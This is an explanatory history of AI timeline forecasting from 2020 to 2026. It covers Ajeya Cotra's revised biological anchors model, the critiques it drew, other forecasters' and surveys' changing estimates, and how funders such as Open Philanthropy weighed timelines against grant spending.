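The first reason Cotra lists for the change is a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the tasks in machine-learning research, which should take a smaller model than automating every field. This would speed up AI development many times over, and systems that could automate the rest of science would soon follow. If people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist on their own, AI developers that made the field ten times faster would shorten that to one year.

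Cotra credits this change in her argument to discussions with Carl Shulman, Paul Christiano and others, and cites no experiment. One reader replied that human labour may not be what limits AI research. The reader argued that the best recent scores in mathematics and general knowledge had come from fairly simple methods and enormous amounts of compute, and that removing people would not make the computers run faster. If so, automating researchers would speed up the field by much less than ten times.

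Cotra had also thought that a transformative model would need meta-learning, or learning how to learn, so that it could pick up unfamiliar skills as quickly as people do. Training that ability might require a model to master many difficult skills, each taking hours, so she had raised her estimate of the effective horizon length to several hours. By 2022 she thought the earliest transformative models could do without meta-learning. AI development provides a lot of code to train on and involves many small changes whose results a program can check, so a model that learned slowly from short tasks might still speed up the work.

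Cotra explicitly denied that GPT-3's most striking ability, picking up a task from a few examples, was much evidence on this question. A person who knows French and English can tell at once from two sample translations that the task is to translate, so a model that does the same has solved a problem with a very short horizon. She would have been more impressed by a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours. She had seen little sign that developers could train this kind of learning more cheaply than she had thought.

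Cotra's third reason was the addition of an explicit "GPT-N" anchor, for the possibility that a language model of roughly brain size would be enough for transformative AI, perhaps with some further reinforcement learning. The short-horizon anchor had assumed an average of about 32 subjective seconds per data point, compared with about one second for a language model, so the new anchor implies about 32 times less compute. At the growth rates in Cotra's model, that brings the date forward by nearly four years. The anchor's name and one-second horizon came from GPT-3, but Cotra had already thought of the possibility in 2020 and found it less salient then. She says the lower bar for transformative AI led her to take it more seriously.

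Cotra also wanted to replace her simple trend lines for spending and research progress. If AI products made money, companies would invest more in chips and algorithms, which would then improve faster. AI systems might also start doing part of the research. Shulman had raised the point, and Tom Davidson, another researcher, had worked it out in more detail. This too is an argument about how to forecast, although it would become stronger as products began to sell.

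The next reason is that deep learning had kept improving with scale. Cotra's model already gave an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would work with a large but attainable amount of compute, so two more years of improvement raised her confidence only modestly. Another reason is that progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted. Cotra was unsure how much weight to give this, because she had not followed individual results closely and her model was not very informative about the near term. As she put it, nobody knows how good mice would be at coding if people had bred them for it.

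The last item on the list is a correction unrelated to GPT-3. Cotra had assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, but three separate adjustments, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, put the true figure about 9.4 times higher, a difference of 3.2 doublings. If training became more affordable only through cheaper hardware, with a doubling every two and a half years, the correction would bring the date forward by eight years. But algorithms improve and spending grows too. Together, the trends in her model multiply what a developer can achieve by about 2.5 each year, so the correction brings the date forward by two and a half years. With growth of 3.6 times a year, a figure that later assessments attribute to the model, the shift is less than two years.

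### Reasons for expecting it later

Cotra thought the reasons to expect a later date were much weaker. One was the Chinchilla rule that training data should grow as fast as model size. This pushed the date later in her model, although most people took it as a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. She fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain and then asked how much data a network of that size needs. For a network 1,000 times larger than the ones researchers had measured, her old rule required about 250 times more data and the new one requires 1,000 times more, which raises the compute requirement by a factor of four.

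A reader objected that a better recipe for training can't make the goal harder to reach, since developers can still use the old one. That is right if the goal is a particular loss, but not if one assumes that the brain's size and training were well matched, because then a network of that size needs more training than the old rule suggested. That is a lot to assume, since evolution can't easily double an animal's lifespan to give it more data. Brains may therefore be larger than they would need to be with unlimited data, and a smaller network with more training might do as well.

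Cotra also considered how few useful products language models had yielded by 2022. She had expected more, such as assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, and coding tools that people liked better than OpenAI's Codex. The shortfall suggested that the models were less impressive than they looked, or that making them economically useful was harder than she had thought. Some readers instead blamed large companies' fear of bad publicity. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months after her update.

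Cotra still rejected some beliefs that often accompany short timelines. She didn't expect a sudden improvement in AI from somebody discovering a core of general intelligence. She also thought there was only about a 15% chance that a training run costing less than $10 billion would produce transformative AI.

### How much GPT-3 can explain

Of Cotra's seven reasons for shorter timelines, the top four are mainly new arguments, two are observations and one is a correction. She uses GPT-3 as the model for the third reason. It may also have influenced the observations indirectly, because many of the systems that did well between 2020 and 2022 followed GPT-3's approach. Cotra describes the whole change as gradual and says no especially sharp shift prompted her to write.

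In May 2021 Filan asked her what could change her weights for the anchors within five years. She said she would change them if a model learned a long-horizon task with much less compute than the horizon implied, for instance a puzzle game that takes good players an hour per level and gives no score along the way. By August 2022 she had still seen little evidence of this, but her median had moved by ten years because she had changed her mind about which tasks mattered.

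GPT-3 may still have affected Cotra's forecast indirectly. It is much easier to imagine language models automating AI research after seeing them write code, and GPT-3 may have led her to reconsider short-horizon training. It may also have convinced her friends, who then influenced her. She wrote that most of her social circle had accepted short timelines, and that for two years she had constantly heard that hers were too long and almost never that they were too short. She did not list GPT-3 among her reasons for moving from 2050 to 2040, and her list can't show how large any indirect effect was.

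### Objections to the forecasts

Readers of the 2022 post noticed that Cotra's probabilities rose unevenly. She gave 15% to the four years from 2036 to 2040, nearly 4% a year, but only 10% to the following decade, or 1% a year. Someone who held these views and reached 2040 without transformative AI would give it only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Cotra replied that spending on training was rising fast from a low base and could not do so forever. If this spending boom ended without transformative AI, the inputs would grow more slowly, and the probability would rise more slowly too. Her critics agreed, but pointed out that nobody could know the boom would end in 2040, so her probabilities should have risen more smoothly.

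Cotra's near-term forecast was easier to criticize. Her figures implied a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026 and only another 5% by 2030. She conceded that 2026 looked too early and was tempted to move that 10% to 2027 or 2028. Her probabilities were rough impressions that she expected to change, so a funder would have been unwise to base a decision on a difference of two or three years.

Cotra also listed incentives that could have biased her revision. She had a reason to move too little, because a large revision makes a forecaster look unreliable. But shorter timelines also made her career choice look better and matched what her friends believed, which could have led her to move too far. It is unclear from her list which bias was stronger. She later shortened her timelines again, which may have been because she had moved too little in 2022 or because new evidence kept coming in.

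Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in late 2021. He expected AI sooner and, according to Astral Codex Ten, had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He thought comparisons with biology had never worked for predicting when AI would arrive. In the imagined dialogue in Scott Alexander's 2022 essay, the Yudkowsky character predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another such estimate putting AI 30 years away. More specifically, Yudkowsky argued that researchers would discover new methods, making calculations based on the old ones irrelevant.

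In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answered that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. She had not claimed that developers would build transformative AI by scaling up 2020 methods, or that her compute estimates settled the date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with critics about most of the specific weaknesses they had found, but still valued the method for setting rough limits. Training one enormous network is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date when someone can afford it is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, and a cleverer method would only bring that arrival forward.

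This defence is reasonable, but if the model provides only an upper limit on the date, its median is not a best guess, and people who quoted 2050 as the expected date were misusing it. Karnofsky nonetheless called the model the biggest input to his timelines apart from his trust in other people's judgement. He helped to lead Open Philanthropy, so the model mattered there even though Cotra had warned that it was not the institution's view.

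Nostalgebraist, a sceptical blogger, made a different complaint, that the elaborate model amounted to assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If compute gets cheap enough, even rerunning evolution becomes affordable. A point Nostalgebraist added almost in passing turned out to matter more. Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about classifying images, and had admitted to spending less time on that forecast than on any other part of the model.

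### What later data did to the model

Davidson published a successor to the model in January 2023. He added a feedback loop that Cotra had left out, in which AI systems speed up AI research, and this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra's own revision was about the same size, and she had credited his research on the subject five months before he published. But she ranked the feedback loop fourth among her reasons, so it can't explain her whole revision.

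By 2025 there were five years of data to compare with the assumptions. John Crox used Epoch AI's measurements to check those in Davidson's model, and most of his findings also apply to Cotra's. Alexander drew on them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective published on Astral Codex Ten early in 2026. By his account, Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute, which combines raw compute with gains from better algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it had grown by a factor of 10.7. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030.

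A rough calculation gives similar results. GPT-3's training took 3 × 10²³ operations and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, a gap of eleven powers of ten. At the measured rate, effective compute would close the gap in about eleven years, by 2031. If it grew 2.5 times a year, the product of the trends Cotra assumed after 2025, it would take about 28 years, until 2048. Alexander's figure of 3.6 therefore seems to overstate the growth rate in her original model.

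Alexander attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times more efficient each year, when the measured figure was 3.0. That difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. Companies had also lengthened their training runs, which neither forecaster had allowed for.

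Two of Cotra's choices lowered her estimate. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition, then lengthened it, reasoning that researchers can improve more easily on a narrow benchmark than on a broad ability that nobody can yet measure. Using the 16 months unchanged would have raised her yearly gain to about 1.7, closing less than a third of the gap to 3.0, so most of the error came from the choice of task. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve far faster on hard problems at the frontier than on easy ones where researchers have already found most of the savings.

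The effective horizon length, which had worried Cotra so much, turned out to matter less. Alexander points out that removing every anchor except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Faster growth in effective compute also reduces the effect of an error in the horizon. If the true horizon is a thousand times longer than expected, the forecast date moves nearly eight years later with 2.5-fold annual growth, but only three years later with 10.7-fold growth.

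In his retrospective, Alexander partly agrees with Yudkowsky's critique. As of early 2026, no new method had made Cotra's measurements irrelevant, and progress had been about as smooth as she had assumed. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before 2050 if either deep learning paid off quickly or someone found a better approach, and deep learning had paid off quickly. Alexander also quotes Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the model in 2022 and thought it overconfident because Cotra had used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Ranges would have left more room for early dates.

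Transformative AI had not arrived, so Alexander was grading Cotra's forecast against newer forecasts. The data do establish that Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute. If her estimates of the compute required were about right, this error alone would have made her median too late. The error was detectable in 2020, because Hernandez and Brown's paper contained faster rates for some language and game-playing systems. A reader who took those rates seriously could have reached a date well before 2050.

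Cotra later shortened her timelines much further. The dates she gave in a forum comment imply a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032, whereas her 2020 model gave about 5% and about 10% for the same dates. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because the dates in the comment are for a less demanding milestone than transformative AI.

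## When other forecasters changed their estimates

Many other people published AI timelines in these years, and some changed their estimates sooner than Cotra did, and by much more. The biggest changes came in the summer of 2020, among people already worried about AI, and more followed in the spring and summer of 2022. Machine-learning researchers as a whole hardly changed their estimates until after ChatGPT was released.

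### Short timelines in 2017

Most of these forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary, and AGI could arrive some years before it transforms the economy.

In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord ran a forecasting exercise at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's survival. Ord and seven others each drew a curve showing how likely they thought AGI was by any given year, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, and leaving out any one person's forecast doesn't change it.

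Ord published these dates in December 2025, in reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), which had accused effective altruism's Oxford wing of having had bad timelines. Ord took the dates from the original curves, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. But only eight people took part, and the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, was not among them.

In the same discussion, William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, described a "Great AI Timelines Scare" that happened in 2017. As he remembers it, a couple of leading safety researchers had started to argue that AGI might be five years away, mainly because they thought enlarging existing systems would bring much of the progress needed. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, had also frightened people. Many others at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's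 staff, expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

Some people therefore found the scaling argument persuasive three years before GPT-3. Anyone from Ord's exercise who still had a median of 2034 in 2020 could have taken GPT-3 as confirmation and kept the same date.

### Summer 2020

In the summer of 2020, the robotics researcher Alex Irpan published *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, in which he revised a forecast he had made in 2015. He moved his median from 2050 to 2045 and the date by which he saw a 10% chance from 2045 to 2035. He left the 90% date at 2070.

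GPT-3 prompted him to write the post, but he had already changed his estimates before people began experimenting with the model. He had previously expected a shortage of labelled data to slow the field. By his calculation, a model ten times larger needs 4 to 50 times more data, and people would have had to label all of it. By 2020 several methods, including GPT-3's, were learning well from unlabelled data. He had also neglected improvements in research tools, where ten gains of 26% multiply to a tenfold gain. He now credited compute with 65% of progress, up from 50%.

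Irpan's post inspired three people to set up a public forecasting exercise on LessWrong that month. In *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), participants drew probability distributions for when human-level AGI would arrive and explained them. The organisers' summary, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, counts 14 forecasts. Their combined median, weighted by readers' votes, was June 2047, but the most likely date was November 2033. Individual medians ranged from 2030 to after 2100.

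The forecast by Ethan Perez, a machine-learning researcher, shows how the most likely date can be much earlier than the median. He gave a 3/4 chance that scaling and refining current methods would produce a language model with human-level ability, a 2/3 chance that developers could then add vision, and a 1/2 chance that they could add the ability to act in the world. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of AGI from existing methods, probably around 2029. If that failed, he thought AGI would need breakthroughs that nobody could date, so he spread the other 75% over the rest of the century and beyond. His median was 2046. Evidence that scaling works would raise the early peak much more than it would move the median.

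People who had seen GPT-3 still disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, gave it a 39% chance of arriving before 2030, while another participant, who posted as SDM, gave it 5%. SDM was impressed by GPT-3 but thought that long-term planning would take separate breakthroughs. Kokotajlo thought that increasing compute by a few more powers of ten might be enough. A third person suggested a bet at odds halfway between their estimates, in which Kokotajlo would win $78 if AGI came before 2030 and SDM would win $22 if it didn't. Kokotajlo pointed out that if he won, he would either be dead or have much less need of money.

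Another participant used a rule that does not depend on GPT-3, which assumes that something has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. AI research began in 1956 and was 64 years old in 2020, so under this rule it has an even chance of reaching AGI by 2084. The participant gave this estimate heavy weight but also considered what would happen if current methods scaled.

Kokotajlo had one of the largest recorded changes. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reconstructs his earlier views. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he now works in. Early in 2020 he gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which suggests a median of about 2050. In the August thread his median was about 2035. In November he gave a 50% chance of reaching a "point of no return" by 2030, which is not quite the same as AGI. His median for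 AGI was 2029 in both August 2021 and early 2022. Nearly all of this twenty-year change therefore took place in 2020, and most of it between the early months and August, a period in which both the scaling laws and GPT-3 came out.

After seeing what GPT-3 could write, one LessWrong commenter went from expecting an even chance of AGI within 40 years to expecting it within ten. But a participant in the August thread complained that many people had changed their minds too much because of GPT-3. Safety researcher Rohin Shah's median estimate was about 2040 in 2019 and became later after he read Cotra's report. He then moved it earlier again, but only to about 2045.

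### Spring and summer 2022

Thousands of people forecast on the website Metaculus, which gives more weight to users with good records. Its two most popular AI questions are about when a single system will pass a set of tests for general ability. One uses an easier set, which includes a school-leaving exam and a video game, and the other uses a harder set, which includes assembling a Lego model. According to *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023), the forecast for the easier set began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason. Around April 2022 it fell sharply again, to about 2030. ChatGPT and GPT-4 later had little effect.

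Google had published its large language model PaLM that April, and DeepMind followed in May with Gato, one network that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. Metaculus users who explained their forecasts mostly mentioned PaLM. One wrote that GPT-3 had only suggested a plausible scaling law, and that the new results confirmed it continued to hold. Another thought Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically.

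These forecasts are good for dating large moves, but they can't establish how far any one person moved. The two questions use different tests and have gone up and down together, so the wording of one of them probably didn't cause the drops, but a change in who was forecasting might have. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that a combined forecast can move when different people take part, even if no individual changes their mind. Kokotajlo returned to the question in April and May 2022 after about two years without forecasting on it. He remarked that dramatic news leads people to think through old arguments again, so a revision can coincide with an event without resulting from it. Forecasts on other Metaculus questions could be very unstable. In 2020 a LessWrong reader reported that the median for an explosion in economic growth had jumped from 2093 to 2189 within about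 a week.

Better evidence comes from a contest in which forecasters predicted scores on published tests. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, set it up in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Some 60 to 70 people competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per test. They predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years. The results for 2022 were:

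| Test | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognise images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, AI systems had almost reached 52%, the score forecasters expected for 2025. Progress was slower than forecast on only one test, which was also the only test of robustness, a property that matters for safety.

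The timing makes the MATH result a little less damning for the forecasters. Google's Minerva alone raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and Google published it on the day the forecast closed. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But forecasters had given almost no weight to a jump of that size at any point in the year.

Until then there had been no clear sign that forecasters were underestimating how fast AI would progress. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions had found weak, inconclusive evidence that they were overestimating it. Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 AI questions from Metaculus in 2019, so it was following the subject closely before GPT-3.

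Eli Lifland, a skilled forecaster who took part in the contest, changed his timelines because of it. In 2021 his median had been 2060, partly because he thought people who worked on AI safety tended to have short timelines to begin with. In July 2022, two years after GPT-3 became public, he moved it to about 2050 and roughly doubled his probability of transformative AI by 2036, to 20%. He said that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU".

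Matthew Barnett was another researcher with long timelines. A forecast in the 2020 thread that is probably his has a median of 2079, which a later note moves to about 2060. In 2022 he offered to bet against people with short timelines, but by December he had changed his mind. *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) gave a median of 2047 for AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Barnett had used GPT-3 before but was never good at writing prompts for it, and ChatGPT showed him that language models could already reason better than he had thought. He put this down to his earlier ignorance rather than to any major new ability. He had also built a quantitative model with a median of 2037, and he now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years, instead of the 20 he had previously imagined.

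### Machine-learning researchers

Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. She received 352 replies in 2016 (a 21% response rate) and about 740 in the summer of 2022 (17%). Both surveys asked the same questions, including when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in 2016 and about 2060 in 2022, a change of roughly one year over a period that included GPT-3's release.

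Another version of the question was when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The answer should be much the same, but the median was about a century later than for the first version, at 2138 in 2016 and 2164 in 2022. Many respondents worked on specific technical problems and had probably never thought about the subject in those terms, so they may have had no settled view to revise.

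In the autumn of 2023 Grace's group repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, 13 and 48 years earlier than in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the two surveys. The third survey also covered more journals and conferences, and only 45 people had answered both of the first two, so the surveys did not follow a fixed group. Still, if GPT-3 had convinced researchers in general that AGI was close, the 2022 survey should have shown this.

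Respondents in 2022 weren't following progress very closely. Their median estimate for when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series was 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. Alexander also found five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years and that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey ended. He suspects that people often choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable and give the same number whenever they are asked. If they did only that, their dates would have become six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas keeping to their original dates would have meant no change. Across 32 milestones, the median date became three years later, halfway between the two.

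### Superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 specialists in various risks and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events. Participants made forecasts, discussed them and then revised them, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

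Superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run to cost about $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. GPT-3 had cost roughly $5 million, so they expected spending to double about every 17 months until 2024, every four years from then until 2030, and every 12 or 13 years after that. Cotra had assumed a cost of $1 billion in 2025, more than three times the superforecasters' estimate for 2050.

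That disagreement alone could change a timeline by more than a decade. Under Cotra's assumptions, a developer could afford a training run of 3 × 10³⁴ operations in about 2045, when it would cost about $290 billion. A developer with only $300 million to spend would have to wait until about 2057, because cheaper computation and better algorithms would take about 12 years to halve the price another ten times.

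The $35 million forecast was far too low. The superforecasters' initial forecasts for MATH were also poor, with only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva's 50% came out while they were forecasting, and they later raised their estimates. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several groups on MATH and MMLU and ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself highest, followed by the tournament's AI specialists, its superforecasters and finally the forecasters on Hypermind. The tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so he had to judge its participants partly by comparing their forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

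*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from these results that machine-learning researchers had learned to make better-calibrated forecasts by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Those questions covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI.

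### Who moved, and when

The table gives median dates. Definitions differ from row to row, so only the changes along a row are comparable.

| Forecaster | Before GPT-3 | After GPT-3, to end of 2021 | 2022, before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | About 2050 | 2029 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Irpan | 2050 (in 2015) | 2045 | – | – |
| Lifland | – | 2060 | 2050 | 2038 (in 2024) |
| Barnett | – | 2079 (probably his) | – | 2047 |
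| Metaculus, easier tests | 2055 | 2033, then later again | About 2030 | Little change |
| Researcher surveys, all tasks | 2061 (in 2016) | – | About 2060 | 2047 |

In the summer of 2020, large revisions came mainly from people who followed arguments about scaling and were already concerned about AI. Two years later, PaLM and the MATH result persuaded some who had wanted more evidence. Cotra also revised her estimate in August 2022, but mostly for other reasons. Metaculus forecasts changed both times, but unusually many Metaculus users worry about AI, so they don't represent the public. Some, like Kokotajlo and Lifland, also wrote on LessWrong.

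Donors who listened to that community could therefore have had a reason to give more in late 2020 and a stronger one by mid-2022, while those who relied on surveys of researchers would have seen almost no change until Grace's group published its third survey in January 2024.

### How forecasters influenced one another

These revisions are not independent evidence. Barnett shortened his timelines partly because almost everyone else was shortening theirs, though he made some allowance for a bandwagon effect. Lifland cited Kokotajlo's work as well as the test results. His earlier probabilities had been close to ones that Karnofsky had published, and he had started his own forecast from Cotra's report. In the 2020 thread, Perez raised his chance of no AGI this century from 5% to 15% after a colleague commented on his reasoning.

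Forecasters are sensible to learn from each other, but this makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose one forecaster shortens their timeline by five years because of Minerva. A second shortens theirs by five years because of Minerva and by another two because the first one did. A donor who hears from both may think that two experts have independently concluded that AI is near, when most of the change comes from one mathematics test.

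The published record also overrepresents people with unusual or newly changed views, because they have more reason to publish than people whose estimates stayed the same after GPT-3. In the 2020 thread, readers' votes determined how much each forecast counted, so opinions popular on LessWrong had more influence on the combined date.

Other people kept short timelines private. One forum user recalls a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The user says the speakers took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so openly, in case it encouraged others to start developing AI. Separately, a participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the persuasion tournament declined to forecast MMLU scores because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

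### What a median can hide

Irpan's median moved by five years, but his 10% date, which may matter more to a funder, moved by ten.

A median also doesn't show what a forecaster would expect if AGI failed to arrive early. In August 2020 Kokotajlo's distribution implied that if there was still no AGI by 2040, it would have only about a 30% chance of ever arriving, or at least of arriving this century. He thought that by then AI research might have stagnated or a disaster might have interrupted it. Someone with the same median who expected steady progress would be far more confident that AGI would arrive after 2040. A funder advised by Kokotajlo would therefore have more reason to spend quickly than one advised by that second forecaster.

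A group's median can hide even more differences among its members. In Ord's exercise, five of the eight people chose dates from 2032 to 2035, but one person's median was 45 years later than the midpoint. In the LessWrong thread, some participants were forecasting transformative AI, while one required a system that made no silly mistakes. Part of the range from 2030 to after 2100 therefore came from participants forecasting different things.

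### How the forecasts have fared

Only one of the medians from 2017, 2024, has clearly proved too early. The medians clustered in the early 2030s are close to what Kokotajlo and Lifland now expect. Their own medians were 31 years apart in 2021, but by January 2026 they were the end of 2030 and the beginning of 2035. Both define AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

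Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 from the end of 2022 until early 2025, then moved it later in several steps as progress fell short of his expectations. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that AI has advanced at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. The group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again in mid-2026.

Barnett's dates have changed little, because he is forecasting a much larger economic effect. At the end of 2025 he put transformative AI at about 2045, and he argued that Cotra's original 2050 forecast was still reasonable under her definition of transformative AI. People who say her forecast has failed are often thinking of AGI.

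Forecasts of specific abilities are easier to judge, and many were too cautious. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by 2066. In 2022 they said 2037, but by 2026 AI was already solving long-open problems in mathematics. Even recent forecasts have gone out of date within months. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how a January prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete that year already looked too conservative in early March.

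## What funders said about timelines and spending

A new forecast could change AI safety funding only by persuading one of the few people who decided on grants. Holden Karnofsky oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, and Nick Beckstead led the Future Fund for the nine months it existed. Both published probabilities and explained what depended on them. Karnofsky's probabilities barely changed after GPT-3, and Beckstead expected powerful AI later than nearly all the forecasters who had revised their timelines.

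### Karnofsky's probabilities before and after GPT-3

In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and he called the estimate moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He had looked at a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a median date of 2024 for a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs, but he suspected that they had answered without much thought. He learned little from comparisons between computers and the brain, which Cotra later built her model on.

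Karnofsky relied mainly on long conversations with three researchers who were close friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They went through recent progress and tried to list the main remaining technical problems. He admitted that three friends early in their careers were not a representative sample. He also didn't expect to convince many readers, because nobody had written the conversations down.

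In 2019 Muehlhauser repeated the figure of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 as Open Philanthropy's own view. More than a year after GPT-3, Karnofsky's essay *AI Timelines*, part of his 2021 series "Most Important Century", put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

Repeating the 2036 figure implied a small increase in the yearly chance of transformative AI. Five of the original twenty years had passed without it, so the same 10% now covered only fifteen. Spread evenly, a 10% chance is about 0.5% a year over twenty years and about 0.7% a year over fifteen. That is an increase of a third, whereas Cotra's 2022 revision tripled her odds.

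But 10% was only a minimum. In November 2021 Karnofsky wrote that he could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2036 at 40% or 50%, though not with anyone who put it below 10% or above 50%. He could have privately moved from 12% to 30% in the summer of 2020, an increase in odds about as large as Cotra's two years later, without having to correct anything he had published.

Karnofsky, who was in charge of the field's largest budget, has since indicated that GPT-3 did not noticeably shorten his timelines. Replying to Yudkowsky, who had criticised Open Philanthropy's forecasts, he pointed to the November 2021 passage as the best public account of his views at that time and, broadly, for several years before. He may be misremembering, but the account makes him look slow, so he had little reason to invent it. He did shorten his timelines later, and now thinks transformative AI is more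 likely than not by about 2031.

Karnofsky said in 2016, four years before GPT-3, that AI would have ranked lower without the 10% estimate. That is a reason to care whether the probability is above some threshold, and he thought it already was. He did not suggest that the budget should grow in proportion to the probability.

### Cotra on money and staff time

At the end of her August 2022 update, Cotra wrote that her shorter timelines should in theory lead Open Philanthropy to put more money into AI and less into other areas such as biological risk. She expected no such effect in practice, because even on its earlier views the organisation would have liked to spend more on AI than it did. It had the money, but too few people to find and judge grants.

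In an invented example, a foundation's staff can find and check $60 million of good AI grants a year. Its directors would like to spend $100 million, then $150 million after they shorten their timelines, but spending stays at $60 million because the staff can't find more good grants. An outsider comparing the forecasts with the budget would conclude that the directors had ignored the forecasts.

A shortage of grantmakers would have held back spending whatever the reason for wanting to spend more. Donors whose shares had risen in value, or who found GPT-3 itself alarming, would have needed the same staff to find projects. Until Open Philanthropy hired more grantmakers, its AI spending could grow mainly through larger grants to groups it already knew. The lack of a jump in spending after GPT-3 would therefore be weak evidence against any explanation in which funders wanted to spend more.

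Because of her revision, Cotra planned to be "more forceful and less sheepish" about urgency when trying to recruit people to work on AI safety or policy. She had also started to think about a period of a few months or a year, shortly before AI systems became able to take over the world, when weaker systems might make very fast progress on safety research. She was unsure whether moving her forecast within the range she had been considering affected many decisions. In the comments, she told a reader that forecasts were also useful for showing outsiders that transformative AI "really could be soon".

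Her remark about money is good evidence because she made it before the Future Fund collapsed and before ChatGPT, in a post mainly about something else. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, not a grantmaker, but three months later she took over the job where the shortage was worst.

### How few people made technical grants

Cotra described that job in September 2023, in a comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs* by Marius Hobbhahn, who had just started a safety research group. Hobbhahn (2023) argued that the field was wasting talent by rejecting so many good applicants. Readers discussed whether money was the problem, and Cotra replied that Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that all its teams working on AI were "quite understaffed".

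She was the only person there whose main job was funding technical research, and nobody worked under her. She had begun making grants in November 2022 and spent the first few months entirely on applicants, mostly academics, who had lost money when FTX collapsed. After that, she spent much of her time renewing existing grants and considering projects that advisers had recommended. She had not invited open applications, because she could not have kept up with them.

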